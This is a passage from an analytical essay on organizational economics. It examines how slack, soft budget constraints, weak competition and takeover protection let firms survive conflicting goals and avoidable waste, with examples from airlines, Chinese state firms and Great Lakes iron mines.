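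A board with a cycle also has to stop voting at some point. If the chair puts X against Y, and then the winner against Z, X wins the first vote and loses the second. The board adopts Z, and the company has lost nothing. The cycle does give the chair power, because whichever plan enters last will win, so Alice could get her favorite every time by holding it back until the final vote.

The board can still lose money if it stops after one pass. Suppose it starts with plan Z, and a consultant arranges for the last proposal to be Z-minus, which is Z plus a needless $10,000 fee for the consultant. Y beats Z, X beats Y, and Z-minus beats X, as long as Alice and Carol still prefer Z to X even with the fee. The board ends up with a plan that all three directors like less than Z, even though no plan came up twice.

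Directors who know the agenda can avoid this. Bob likes X best, but he sees that it would lose to Z-minus, so he votes with Carol to keep Y, which then beats Z-minus. The consultant therefore has to hide the last proposal until the end. Directors can also refuse to hear late proposals. Bales is probably right that these cycles cost most companies little, but ordinary meeting rules explain this at least as well as slack does.

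### How companies treat conflicting goals

There is some evidence that companies pursue their goals one at a time. Greve (2008), in *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, proposed that managers set a target for their firm's size by comparing it with other firms. He found that general insurance firms grew more when they were below this target, especially if they were meeting their performance goals. Managers seem to have turned to size once performance was good enough. However, a company with coherent preferences might do the same if extra profit mattered less to it once it had plenty.

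Airlines are a harder case for Cyert and March. Replacing a model of aircraft after an accident may make an airline safer, but it usually means selling the old planes at a discount and buying new ones at a premium. In *Safe or Profitable?* (2019), Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve used fleet and accident records from around the world to study how airlines responded to accidents that left a plane permanently unfit to fly. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, airlines with above-average safety records increased their aircraft sales after such an accident by 55% if their profits were low and by 29% if their profits were high. Among airlines with below-average safety records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell.

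Gaba and Greve think the struggling airlines replaced planes faster because another crash could have put them out of business. If managers simply dealt with one problem at a time, starting with profit, these airlines should have delayed replacing planes. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, treats this focus on survival as an alternative to shifting attention between goals.

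The study supports the idea that wealth lets an organization react less to a problem, since prosperous airlines were better able to survive a scandal. But reacting less needn't make an airline incoherent. If it mainly wants to stay in business, it has a consistent reason to spend less on preventing a crash it could survive.

A shortage of money did not make the other airlines consistent either. INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* notes that safety records tend to decline when profits are low. Greve suggests that lower-level managers may cut costs in ways that make flying slightly more dangerous, while senior managers buy safer planes, perhaps to compensate. If he is right, scarcity can create a conflict between policies as well as force managers to resolve one.

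Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015) reports that Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied all large American commercial airlines operating from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most common when airlines were close to their profit targets. He told the university that the risk fell as they got further from those targets "in either direction". Airlines far above their targets had fewer accidents than those just meeting them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if spare money led airlines to neglect safety. This is possibly because an airline that has comfortably met its target has less reason to cut corners.

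*Content and process* also describes a 2020 study by Obloj and Sengul, who found that the more goals a company pursued at once, the less likely it was to improve on any one of them. This was true of market share, costs and exports, but not of revenue or profit margins. Having many goals may therefore hurt a company mostly in ways that don't threaten its survival, which would make the problem easier to tolerate.

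None of these findings shows that a company's preferences form a cycle. Showing that would require observing a company repeatedly choosing among the same options, and most researchers have asked a simpler question. Hu (2012), in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, noted that empirical studies of attention to goals had covered at most two goals. Mazzelli et al. (2019), in *Causality rules*, still found that research on how firms respond to their results had focused largely on profitability. The evidence that companies pursue conflicting goals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that slack lets incoherent preferences persist.

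### Slack as managers' waste

The economist Michael Jensen was more critical of spare cash, arguing in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers waste it because they benefit from running a larger company even when shareholders don't. Growth gives managers more power and higher pay, and it creates senior jobs they can promote people into. A company with enough cash can also expand without asking investors for money, so it escapes their scrutiny. This could also explain why Greve's insurers grew most when they were performing well.

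Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and in 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. By then the industry had excess capacity, but it kept spending heavily on exploration and development. Estimates of the return on this spending ranged from less than 60 to 90 cents per dollar. Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about, including a retailer and a maker of office equipment. Jensen attributed some of the poor results to bad luck, such as the collapse of the minerals industry. But investors seem to have disliked the exploration spending even before they knew how it would turn out. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more of it, whereas other industrial companies' share prices tended to rise when they announced new investment.

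On this account, the managers may be coherent. They want a bigger company, they get one, and the shareholders pay for it. The waste looks like the cost of an unresolved conflict, but the remedy is different. Jensen recommended debt, because a company that misses its interest payments can end up in bankruptcy court. If the chair maker owed the bank $20,000 a quarter, its managers would have to deal with the dispute over stock much sooner. Cyert and March's theory gives a reason for caution, since the same payments would use up the slack that keeps both departments cooperating.

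Later events at the oil companies support Jensen's view, at least from the shareholders' point of view. When Phillips, Unocal and Arco cut their spending and returned cash to shareholders, the gains were 20% to 35% of the companies' market value. Arco did this voluntarily, and the other two acted under threat of takeover. But shareholders are only one part of the coalition. Jensen acknowledged that people working on the canceled projects resist such cuts because their careers are threatened, so the cuts often don't happen without a crisis.

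Jensen's theory also suggests that waste can grow with the money available to cover it. Suppose the chair maker's spare income doubles to $40,000 a quarter, and both departments respond by demanding changes twice as large. Each reversal now costs $60,000, so the $200,000 reserve lasts two and a half years instead of five.

Slack also does little to protect the company from choices it can't undo. If the finance department gets its way in April and sells the factory to a developer who demolishes it, no cash reserve will bring it back when the sales department gets its turn in July. The reversals stop only because the company is stuck with its last decision. If the sale leaves it $3 million worse off, it has lost as much in one quarter as it would from 25 years of changing its mind about chairs.

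## Soft budget constraints: survival when someone else covers the loss

The chair maker's reserve of $200,000 ran out after five years because its reversals cost $10,000 a quarter more than it could spare. If a government owned the company and covered the shortfall every quarter, the company could keep making reversals for as long as the payments continued, even with no spare money of its own.

Economists call this a soft budget constraint. János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how state-owned firms behaved under socialism. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, says that a firm's budget constraint softens when another institution, typically the state, will pay for whatever the firm spends beyond its earnings. The help may come as subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The more likely the firm thinks it is to get this help, the softer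 the constraint.

The definition concerns what managers expect, as does *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003). An unexpected rescue keeps a firm alive but can't have influenced how its managers ran it beforehand. Suppose the chair maker's managers would lose $400,000 in future pay if the company closed, and that settling the dispute between sales and finance would take trouble they value at $50,000. If the company will otherwise close, they should settle it. If they think there is a 90% chance that the government will step in, doing nothing has an expected cost of only $40,000, so they leave the dispute alone, even though the company will close if the government doesn't step in.

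A reserve shrinks with every mistake, so managers can see roughly when it will run out. A funder can keep rescuing a firm indefinitely, but it can also stop without warning. Kornai observed that rescues also make firms less sensitive to prices. If the price of timber doubles, a chair maker that has to live on its earnings must use less timber or charge more for its chairs, while one whose losses are covered by the government can carry on as before.

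### Why funders keep paying

Governments often rescue firms to prevent unemployment, but the officials in charge may also have personal reasons. Guriev argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* that officials who supervise a failing state firm would rather keep it running and gamble on a recovery than privatize it, because privatizing it would mean recognizing the loss and admitting their own failure.

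But even a funder that cares only about money may keep paying for projects it regrets funding. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, show this with a model of a bank and an entrepreneur. Suppose a good project costs $10 million and returns $18 million after a year. A bad project costs $10 million now and another $10 million next year, and then returns $15 million. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after spending the first $10 million.

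| Bad project | Bank stops after the first year | Bank continues |
|---|---|---|
| Total spent | $10 million | $20 million |
| Return | nothing | $15 million |
| Bank's overall result | −$10 million | −$5 million |

The bank should never have funded the bad project, which loses $5 million even if all goes well. But once the first $10 million is spent, the bank can get $15 million by spending another $10 million, so it is $5 million better off continuing than stopping. The entrepreneur knows this and won't believe a threat to stop.

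Dewatripont and Maskin assume that an entrepreneur with a bad project gains from finishing it, perhaps in reputation or perks, but would rather not start than have the bank stop her halfway. She applies for the loan because she doesn't believe the bank's threat to stop her.

The bank can survive funding bad projects. Suppose it funds ten projects, half of them bad. The good ones earn it $40 million and the bad ones lose it $25 million, which leaves a profit of $15 million. If it could commit itself to stopping bad projects, only entrepreneurs with good projects would apply, and it would make $40 million. It would therefore pay up to $25 million for a way to make that commitment.

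Nobody in this example has incoherent preferences. The bank wants more money at every stage, as an expected-utility maximizer would. It resembles the Allais ticket holder, who pays a trader not to make an offer, but the ticket holder loses money because of their preferences, whereas the bank loses money because the entrepreneur can predict what it will do. So the fact that a funder keeps paying for losing projects does not show that its preferences conflict.

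### Why small funders can be stricter

The threat to stop funding is more believable if the first bank has no money left and has to bring in a second. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that the value of a finished bad project depends on how closely the first bank supervises it, and that the second bank can't observe this supervision.

For example, suppose a finished bad project is worth either $60 million or nothing. If the bank spends $15 million on supervision, the project has a 50% chance of success, so it is worth $30 million on average, or $15 million after subtracting the cost of supervision, as before. Without supervision, the chance of success is 15%, and the project is worth $9 million on average.

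A large bank that can fund the whole project will supervise it and continue, since that leaves the bank $5 million better off than stopping. A small bank has to borrow the second $10 million. A lender that expects good supervision will ask for $20 million if the project succeeds, which is worth $10 million at a 50% chance. The small bank would then keep $40 million from a success. Supervising would bring it $20 million on average, less the $15 million cost, for a gain of $5 million. Not supervising would give it a 15% chance of $40 million, worth $6 million, so it would rather not supervise. The lender can work this out too, and won't lend $10 million to a project worth $9 million without supervision. The project therefore stops, and entrepreneurs who foresee this don't propose bad projects.

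In general, dividing the money between banks changes the outcome if

$$\Pi^{*} > L > \Pi^{**}$$

where *L* is the second loan, *Π\** is what finishing the project is worth when one bank pays for everything, and *Π\*\** is what it is worth when two banks share the funding. (Both values are net of supervision.) Here they are $15 million and $9 million, on either side of the $10 million loan. If the badly supervised project were worth $12 million, the second bank would lend and bad entrepreneurs would apply again. Having many funders is therefore no guarantee of discipline.

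When it does work, it can also deter excellent projects that take two years, which a small bank will have trouble funding for the same reason. Dewatripont and Maskin show that capable entrepreneurs may instead choose quick projects with smaller profits. If they do, banks have reason to stay small, because a large bank would attract mostly bad long projects. An economy of large banks and long projects can also sustain itself, and in their model everyone can be better off that way, even though the banks lose money on some bad projects. They suggest that this might help explain why German and Japanese companies seemed less focused on short-term results than British and American ones.

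A funder that tolerates losses isn't necessarily making a mistake. If it can't tell a project that will pay off late from one that never will, it may do better to fund both. An agent with conflicting preferences could then keep its funding because it looks like an agent with a long-term plan. This matters for premise 4, which requires something to correct or replace incoherent agents.

### Hungary and China

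Kornai argued, in Dewatripont and Maskin's summary, that firms in socialist economies paid little attention to profit because they knew the state would cover their losses. Without the threat of bankruptcy, inefficient firms multiplied. When Hungary moved to a market economy, it cut subsidies from 12% to less than 3% of GDP, and bankruptcies and liquidations jumped. This suggests that rescues had been keeping some firms in business, although Hungarian companies also lost many of their export markets when the Soviet bloc collapsed. In the 1990s, private firms, especially small ones, came to face hard budgets, but state-owned firms still had soft ones.

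The evidence from China is more detailed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Privatization's Impacts on State-Owned Enterprises*, report that 40.6% of state-owned firms were unprofitable in 1998, with losses equal to 1.4% of the country's GDP. They also looked for "zombie" firms, which can't cover their costs and survive on support. They first calculated the minimum interest each firm would owe on its loans at the banks' prime rates. They counted a firm as a zombie if its operating profits, excluding government subsidies, were below that minimum and it either paid less interest than the minimum or already had debts of more than half its assets and was borrowing more. For example, a factory that owed 100 million yuan at a prime rate of 6% would have a minimum of 6 million yuan. It would be a zombie if it made 2 million yuan without subsidies and the bank charged it only 1 million in interest.

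By this definition, more than 40% of state-owned industrial firms were zombies in 2000 and fewer than 15% were in 2012. China privatized many of these firms between those years. Wang and colleagues matched privatized firms with similar firms that stayed in state hands and compared how the two groups changed. Three years after privatization, output per worker was about 30% higher at the privatized zombies than at those the state had kept. Healthy firms gained much less from privatization.

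The comparison with other zombies is needed because firms selected in a bad year tend to improve anyway. But matching can only account for differences that appear in the data, and private buyers may have known which zombies were worth saving. New owners also changed several things at once. They may have replaced managers and ended old disputes as well as losing access to easy money, so the 30% doesn't measure the effect of soft budgets alone, still less the effect of conflicting preferences. It does show that a firm can survive for years while producing far less than it could.

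Privatization didn't always end the support. Harrison, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Can a Tiger Change Its Stripes?*, compared medium and large Chinese firms from 1998 to 2013:

| | Privatized firms compared with firms that were always private |
|---|---|
| Interest rate | 1.87 percentage points lower |
| Loans, as a share of output | 33.6 percentage points higher |
| Subsidies, as a share of output | 0.22 percentage points higher |
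| Return on assets | 7.29 percentage points lower |

The loan figures are rough because they count all of a firm's short-term liabilities, which normally include unpaid bills. A firm that paid its suppliers late would therefore appear to have a large, cheap loan. Old loans on favorable terms might also explain the low interest rates, but Harrison and colleagues found that rates changed as soon as a firm was privatized, which counts against that explanation.

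Privatized firms' return on assets rose by 1.89 percentage points, and their annual productivity growth by 2.4 points, compared with firms that stayed state-owned. They still earned much less than their private competitors, and the remaining support may have given them time to become more efficient.

More recent data link subsidies directly to survival. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do government subsidies lead to TFP losses?*, studied companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges from 2007 to 2022. Subsidies made unproductive firms less likely to exit and more likely to become zombies, and they lowered overall total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labor, capital and other inputs combined. Governments may subsidize firms that are already in trouble, which would exaggerate the link between subsidies and zombies. That wouldn't so easily explain why subsidized firms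 exit less, since troubled firms should exit more. Subsidies created zombies more readily in central and western China, but zombies reduced productivity more in the east, where competition is stronger.

Closing zombie firms may not be the best way to raise productivity. In *Zombie firms, state subsidies and aggregate productivity*, Gao (2025) found that zombies among Chinese manufacturers were larger and less productive than other firms and received higher rates of subsidy. Part of the difference in subsidies comes from the way researchers identify zombies. In Gao's model, making subsidy rates more equal across firms raised productivity more than making it easier for zombies to close. This may be because unequal subsidies also distort competition among firms that aren't zombies.

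### Duties imposed by the state

Tan and Lin (1999), in *Policy Burdens, Accountability, and the Soft Budget Constraint*, hold the state responsible for losses at its firms because it gives them unprofitable duties. It may require them to keep workers they don't need, pay generous pensions, or stay in an industry that the government considers strategic. Because it caused some of the losses, the state can hardly refuse to cover them.

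A government that imposes costs on a state firm has trouble telling which of the firm's losses it caused. Suppose a state factory must keep 200 surplus workers, at a cost of 8 million yuan a year, and reports a loss of 12 million. The managers blame the whole loss on the surplus workers, but 4 million comes from the factory repeatedly switching between two products because its departments can't agree. If the ministry can't verify this, it either pays the full 12 million or risks closing the factory for losses the government imposed. Lin and Lee, in *Policy Burden, Moral Hazard and Soft Budget Constraint*, find that managers who have this excuse make less effort. They argue that the government's second-best solution is often to take production decisions away from the managers.

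Competition makes soft budgets more likely on this account. A factory with a protected market can charge enough to pay for its surplus workers. If rivals with no duty to keep surplus workers enter, prices fall and the factory needs a subsidy. Lin and Li (2008), in *Policy burden, privatization and soft budget constraint*, reach this conclusion for firms with policy burdens, and add that privatizing such a firm without lifting its burdens makes the problem worse. Lin and Lee likewise expect a private firm to ask for more subsidies than a state firm with the same duties, presumably because its owners can keep the money.

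This seems to conflict with the large gains that Wang and colleagues found at privatized zombie firms, but the state may have released those firms from their duties when it sold them. The cheap loans that Harrison and colleagues found could be payment for duties that remained. Neither study settles this, because that would require measuring what each firm's duties cost it. Hu, Lin and Yan (2021), in *Incentives, Policy Burdens and Supervision Intensity*, note that China's reforms came in three main waves. Each succeeded in selected firms and did less well when the government extended it to most of the others. Hu and colleagues analyze this pattern in terms of policy burdens. A simpler possibility is that officials chose promising firms for the trials.

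If Tan and Lin are right, a firm's conflicting aims may come from its owner. A government that orders a factory to maximize profit and also to keep 200 surplus workers gives it instructions it can't fully obey. The government's own preferences may still be coherent, because it may be willing to give up a certain amount of profit for each job. The test is the same as for Robert, the hospital administrator. If the government pays 40,000 yuan a year to preserve a job at one factory and refuses to pay 20,000 at another, it could preserve more jobs for the same money, unless it has some reason to value the first factory's jobs more. None of the Chinese studies compares the prices the state pays for jobs, so we can't tell from them whether the state was incoherent or just willing to pay a lot for employment.

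### Where the losses go

The survival of a firm with a soft budget says very little about how much it loses. The survival of majority voting was already weak evidence that voting cycles cost companies little, and it is weaker still for a company whose losses somebody else covers. When a funder covers a fraction *s* of the losses from incoherence, the agent's own loss share is

$$\text{loss share} = (1 - s)\,\frac{n \times \ell}{W}$$

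where *n* × *ℓ* is still the year's total loss and *W* the agent's resources. With full cover, *s* is 1 and the agent loses nothing, however incoherent it is. Premise 3 is then false of the agent, although the losses may be very large. The same would be true of an AI agent whose developer paid for its mistakes.

The funder has a loss share too. A ministry with a budget of $1 billion would hardly notice the $40,000 a year spent keeping the chair maker going, which is 0.004% of its budget. If it supported 5,000 such companies, it would spend $200 million a year, or 20%. No company would be less coherent than before, but the ministry would have a pressing reason to act.

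Something like this happened in China. According to Wang and colleagues, the central government gradually accepted privatization because bad loans and failing state firms threatened the banking system and the wider economy. Between 1999 and 2008, the number of state-owned firms in their data fell by about 70%, from 50,541 to 15,593. The firms' size also affected which ones the government released. Harrison and colleagues quote a common summary of its approach in the early 2000s, "grasp the large, let go of the small". A small factory whose managers got on could therefore lose its support while a large one whose managers quarrelled kept it.

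## X-inefficiency and the quiet life: what weak competition permits

Taxpayers cover the losses when a government keeps a failing firm open, but a firm without rivals can pass the cost of its inefficiency on to its customers, who have nowhere else to go. If the chair maker's factory were the only one its customers could reach, it might earn enough to keep reversing its stock policy forever. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", meaning that monopolists can take part of their gains as ease instead of money.

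Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that economists had neglected the more important kind of waste, which occurs when producers get less out of their inputs and technology than they could. He called this X-inefficiency because, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), no existing term seemed to cover all its causes. Economists had mostly studied misallocation, which occurs when an economy makes the wrong amounts of things, as when a monopolist overcharges for chairs and so sells too few.

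Estimates of the cost of misallocation were tiny. One study found that ending monopoly in the United States would raise national income by at most a thirteenth of 1%. The usual formula for the loss, as a share of national income, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{price gap} \times \text{fall in sales} \times \text{monopolized share of the economy}$$

Suppose monopolists control half the economy, charge 20% too much and sell 30% too little. The loss is ½ × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5% of total output. Leibenstein thought a price gap of 8% was more realistic. Sales would then be 12% too low, and the loss would be 0.24%. The loss shrinks with the square of the price gap, which is also why the museum lost little by slightly misjudging its ticket price.

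Wasted inputs don't shrink this way, because the producer pays for them on every unit. If a third of all industries have costs 0.3% higher than necessary, the economy loses 0.1% of its income, about as much as many estimates of the loss from misallocation. Leibenstein thought the true figure was far higher. He cited advisers from the International Labour Organization who had helped factories rearrange their equipment, handle materials better and change how they paid workers. These changes cut labor costs per unit by 50% in chair assembly in Burma, 43% in refrigerator assembly in Israel and 5% in cigarette making in Thailand, apparently without any new capital. For years, one oil refinery in Egypt had produced nearly twice as much per worker as another less than half a mile away. The less productive refinery began to improve quickly when new managers took over the same workforce.

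Leibenstein admitted that he hadn't shown these cases to be typical, but they suggest that large, avoidable losses can last for years in organizations that are in no danger of closing.

### Why managers leave costs high

Managers may not know that their costs are high if they have nobody to compare themselves with. In Leibenstein's model, firms decide how hard to work on their costs by looking at the average cost in their industry. Suppose every firm could make a chair for $80, but the average firm's cost this year, $c_t$, depends on last year's industry average, $c_{t-1}$:

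$$c_t = 40 + 0.6\,c_{t-1}$$

If chairs start at $120, the average cost falls to $112 the next year and $107.20 the year after. It eventually settles at $100, since 40 + 0.6 × 100 = 100. The average firm is then doing as well as it expects its rivals to do, so it stops looking for the other $20 in savings. Having many rivals is therefore not enough if they all have the same bad habits. A monopolist doesn't even have rivals to compare itself with, and neither does Bostrom's singleton.

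Managers also have less to fear from waste when competition is weak. A monopolist that wastes a tenth of its income may still have plenty left to pay its bills, whereas a firm with efficient rivals that wasted as much may have to close.

The reward for effort can be small too, especially for managers who don't own the company. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) report in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* that 90% of chief executives in a representative sample of large American companies owned less than 5% of their firm. A chief executive with a 1% stake who saves the company $1 million gains $10,000.

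Competition may weaken this reward further. Cutting the cost of each chair by a dollar saves a firm with the whole market ten times as much as it saves a firm with a tenth of the market. This may be partly why economists have had trouble proving that competition reduces slack. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, mention a 1983 model in which competition reduces slack and a 1988 paper showing how easily that result can be reversed. Most later models gave ambiguous answers.

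### A consistent taste for ease

The economist George Stigler objected in 1976 that what looks like waste may be someone getting what they want. A manager who avoids a fight with the company's suppliers produces less profit but has a more pleasant time at work. Perelman's *Retrospectives* (2011) places Stigler at the forefront of a "firestorm of criticism" of Leibenstein's idea of X-inefficiency.

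Leibenstein himself wrote that many people will accept worse results in return for less pressure and better relations with their colleagues when competition is light. He still thought this left firms producing less than they could. Stigler argued that ease is also a benefit, and that an economist who leaves it out will see waste where there may be none.

Suppose the chief executive with the 1% stake could save the company $1 million by confronting its suppliers, but would give up $30,000 to avoid the argument. The saving is worth only $10,000 to her, so she leaves things as they are. Then a rival appears, and if costs stay high, she has a 10% chance of losing a job worth $500,000 to her. Confronting the suppliers is now worth $60,000 to her, so she does it. Her preferences are coherent and the same in both cases. Even a dramatic improvement under pressure is therefore not evidence that anyone's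 preferences used to conflict.

As with Robert, the hospital administrator, one would have to show that she trades money for ease at inconsistent rates to find a conflict. If she let the company lose $1 million to avoid a week of arguments at one plant, but went through an equally unpleasant week at another to save $100,000, she could have saved $900,000 more by having the arguments at the first plant instead.

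Some of Leibenstein's cases come close to this. The advisers reported that managers sometimes saw a new method work well in one part of a factory and didn't extend it to the others, although they could easily have done so. But the advisers had done much of the work the first time, so extending the method might have taken more effort from the managers than introducing it had.

According to Leibenstein's *X-Inefficiency Xists* (1978), Stigler also attributed the apparent waste to ignorance. That explanation doesn't fit every case. One mission to Pakistan saved three textile mills about 20 times its own cost in a year. But members of missions there returned to some of the firms they had helped and found the old methods in use again. These managers had seen the better methods at work, but may have found them too much trouble.

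X-inefficiency is therefore of little use for assessing premises 1 and 2, which concern losses caused by incoherence. It is more useful for premise 4, because it shows how long an organization will tolerate an avoidable loss of any kind and what finally makes it act.

### What managers do when they feel safe

Managers who put in too little effort risk a hostile takeover, in which an outsider buys control of the company against their wishes and may replace them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed "business combination" laws that made hostile takeovers harder. In the 1980s, buyers often paid for these takeovers by selling some of the target's assets. Under the new laws, a buyer who acquired a large stake without the board's prior approval had to wait three to five years before selling assets for this purpose.

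Bertrand and Mullainathan used these laws to study how managers behave when they are less threatened by takeovers. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, a New York plant owned by a Delaware corporation gained protection, while one owned by a California corporation did not. Both plants faced the same local economy, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of the law from the effect of a recession in New York. The data covered American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

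| Outcome | Change after a law passed |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | 1.3% higher |
| White-collar wages | about 4% higher |
| Yearly chance of closing or selling a plant (average 9%) | 2.5 percentage points lower |
| Yearly chance of building or buying a plant (average 6.5%) | 1.9 percentage points lower |
| Plant's productivity rank in its industry | 1.3 percentiles lower |
| Return on capital (average 21%) | 0.8 percentage points lower |
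| Company size | no significant change |

Once managers were safe, they opened fewer plants and also closed fewer. This looks more like Hicks's quiet life than Jensen's account, in which managers want to run bigger companies and so should have opened more plants. Closing a plant can mean layoffs and a fight with the union, and opening one can upset the balance of power among managers. Higher wages may also have helped them avoid conflict. The only sign of empire building was that head-office staff grew by roughly a tenth.

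If managers were indulging themselves, they should have done so mostly where competition was weak. Giroud and Mueller tested this with the same laws. They measured each industry's concentration by summing the squares of its firms' market shares, so an industry with two equal firms scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and one with 100 equal firms scores 0.01. After the laws passed, the average company's return on assets fell by 0.6 percentage points, from a typical level of 7.4%. The drop was 1.5 points in the most concentrated fifth of industries and only 0.1 in the least concentrated.

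Input costs, wages and overheads rose too, but only in industries with weak competition. Giroud and Mueller suggest that managers under little pressure avoid haggling with suppliers, unions and departments that want bigger budgets. This resembles Cyert and March's account of slack, in which a firm with money to spare can satisfy competing demands instead of choosing between them.

However, the laws may not be a good test. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, point out that 38 states had earlier anti-takeover laws, which were very strict until a Supreme Court decision in 1982 effectively ended them. Managers in those states were therefore well protected for much of the period that researchers had treated as unprotected. Many companies also had their own defenses or were covered by other kinds of state law. And some had lobbied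 for the new laws, so their later troubles could have been the reason for the law and not its result. (Bertrand and Mullainathan mention that people called Arizona's law the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of that company had all but written it.)

Karpoff and Wittry took these facts into account when they repeated earlier tests of seven company-level outcomes, including return on assets. Business combination laws no longer had a statistically significant effect on four of the seven. For five of the seven, the effect was mainly among companies that had lobbied. Companies with their own defenses showed no significant effect on any outcome. Laws that explicitly allowed "poison pills", which let a board make a hostile takeover very expensive, seemed to matter at least as much as business combination laws.

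Bertrand and Mullainathan partly answer this. They repeated their main tests using only data from 1987 onwards, long after the strict early laws had ended, and still found fewer plant openings, fewer closures and lower productivity. This doesn't address the other defenses or the lobbying. Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, applied newer statistical methods and found "scant evidence" that the laws had any consistent effect on companies. One explanation is that boards could already use poison pills, so the laws added little protection. In that case, we can't learn from the studies how managers behave when they become safer from takeover, because the laws made few of them safer.

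### Iron ore on the Great Lakes

The North American iron ore industry is a better test, because the change in competition was much larger and came from outside. For nearly a century, mines in Minnesota and nearby areas had supplied the steel mills around the Great Lakes without any foreign competition, because ore costs a lot to ship relative to its price. In 1994, for instance, Brazilian ore pellets sold for $38.03 a ton in Europe, and shipping them to Chicago instead cost $17.85 more. Local mines could therefore charge up to $55.88, almost 50% more than the European price, before Brazilian producers would prefer to sell in Chicago.

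In the early 1980s, steel production collapsed in Europe and on the American coasts. The price that Brazilian producers received for iron ore sold to Europe fell by more than 25% between 1982 and 1984, so Chicago became a more attractive market. Brazilian pellets would have cost over 20% more than local ones in Chicago in 1978, but over 20% less a few years later. Owners mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's iron mines and temporarily shut the rest while they considered closing them for good.

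Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that output per hour in American iron mining changed little during the 1970s but doubled between 1980 and 1987. It also doubled in Canada, where the mines came to produce nearly 60% more ore from the same amount of materials. By 1989, the Canadian mines' total factor productivity, which also accounts for machinery, was 48% above its 1981 level, so they could produce the same amount of ore with about a third fewer inputs (1 − 1/1.48 = 0.32).

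Most of this came from changes in work rules. Before the crisis, machine operators weren't allowed to set up or maintain their own machines, do simple repairs, or help the repair staff. The repair staff were divided into close to 30 job classifications, and a worker in one couldn't do a job that belonged to another. When a machine stopped, the operator had to wait for the right person to arrive, even if the fault was trivial. The mines therefore needed more workers and got less use out of their machines. They also wasted materials, many of which are used up even while a machine is idle.

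Under threat of closure, many miners changed these practices voluntarily, and new union contracts relaxed the formal rules. The mines' own studies found that a mine needed two fewer repair workers for every five operators allowed to do this work. At Minnesota's largest mine, the workforce halved, and the share of workers in repairs fell from about half to a quarter. Output returned to its level before the crisis.

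Schmitz considers several other explanations for the productivity gains. There was no major new technology, and the mines were investing less than ever relative to their output. Workers' average skills rose only slightly. Productivity changed little in Australia and Brazil, whose iron ore industries faced little pressure, so a worldwide advance in mining doesn't explain the gains.

### Improving mines or closing them

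Competition can raise an industry's productivity by making existing producers improve or by driving out the worst ones. Suppose two mines work the same number of hours, and one produces 2 tons an hour while the other produces 4, for an average of 3. If the worse mine closes, the average rises to 4, even though the remaining mine has not improved. If instead both mines stay open, change their rules and double their output per hour, the average rises to 6.

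Schmitz separated these effects for Minnesota's eight pellet mines:

| Year | Growth in output per hour since 1980 | Share from mines improving | Share from work shifting between mines | Share from closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 55% | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| 1987 | 122% | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| 1990 | 101% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 1995 | 120% | 101% | −1% | 0% |

Closures never accounted for more than 7% of the gains. Premise 4 allows for either correction or replacement, and in Minnesota, pressure corrected the mines and replaced hardly any. The method measures only output per hour, so it could miss a mine that closed because it wasted materials, but the mines that stayed open clearly made most of the improvement.

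Local competition had not been enough to bring this about. Inland Steel opened a new mine in Minnesota in the late 1970s, but it had essentially the same union contract as the existing mines and paid the same taxes. A newcomer with the same work rules couldn't undercut the others by much, or show them that the rules were unnecessary. Leibenstein's chair makers stay at $100 for a similar reason.

### Who benefited from the old rules

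Stigler's objection applies to the mines too, because some of the apparent waste was income for somebody. Greenwood and Weiss (2013), in *Mining Surplus*, model companies and unions as dividing the industry's surplus before the crisis. A rule that requires extra repair workers is wasteful for the owner but gives those workers good jobs. Local towns also took a share, through a tax of about 10% of the ore's value. When Brazilian ore became a threat, workers lost pay and benefits, many lost their jobs, and the towns cut their taxes.

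The idle machines are harder to explain this way, since nobody gains when an operator waits for a repair worker to cross the mine. The owners could have let operators fix simple faults, kept paying every repair worker, and shared the value of the extra ore. So the old arrangement was probably dominated, like the chair maker's quarterly reversals. But each side may still have had coherent preferences. The union could reasonably have feared that once operators did repairs, the company would stop paying repair workers it no longer needed, which is more or less what happened.

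The mines show that an industry without serious rivals can waste around a third of its inputs for years and survive, though they don't show that competition makes preferences coherent. Slack hid the losses from the old rules without removing them, and the remedy needed hardly any new knowledge or equipment. Slack could also hide the losses from an agent's conflicting preferences, so the agent's long and comfortable survival would be poor evidence that those losses were small.

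It may take a severe threat to reveal such a cost. The American steel industry also had a terrible decade, and it adopted far more new technology than the mines did, but its output per hour rose by only 63%, compared with 103% in iron ore. Schmitz notes that steel was certain to survive in some form, whereas iron ore wasn't. This is only one comparison, between two quite different industries, but it fits what happened in Pakistan, where some firms went back to their old methods after the advisers left. Minnesota's mines, by contrast, were still more than twice as productive in 1995 as in 1980, perhaps because Brazilian producers could return to Chicago if local costs rose again.

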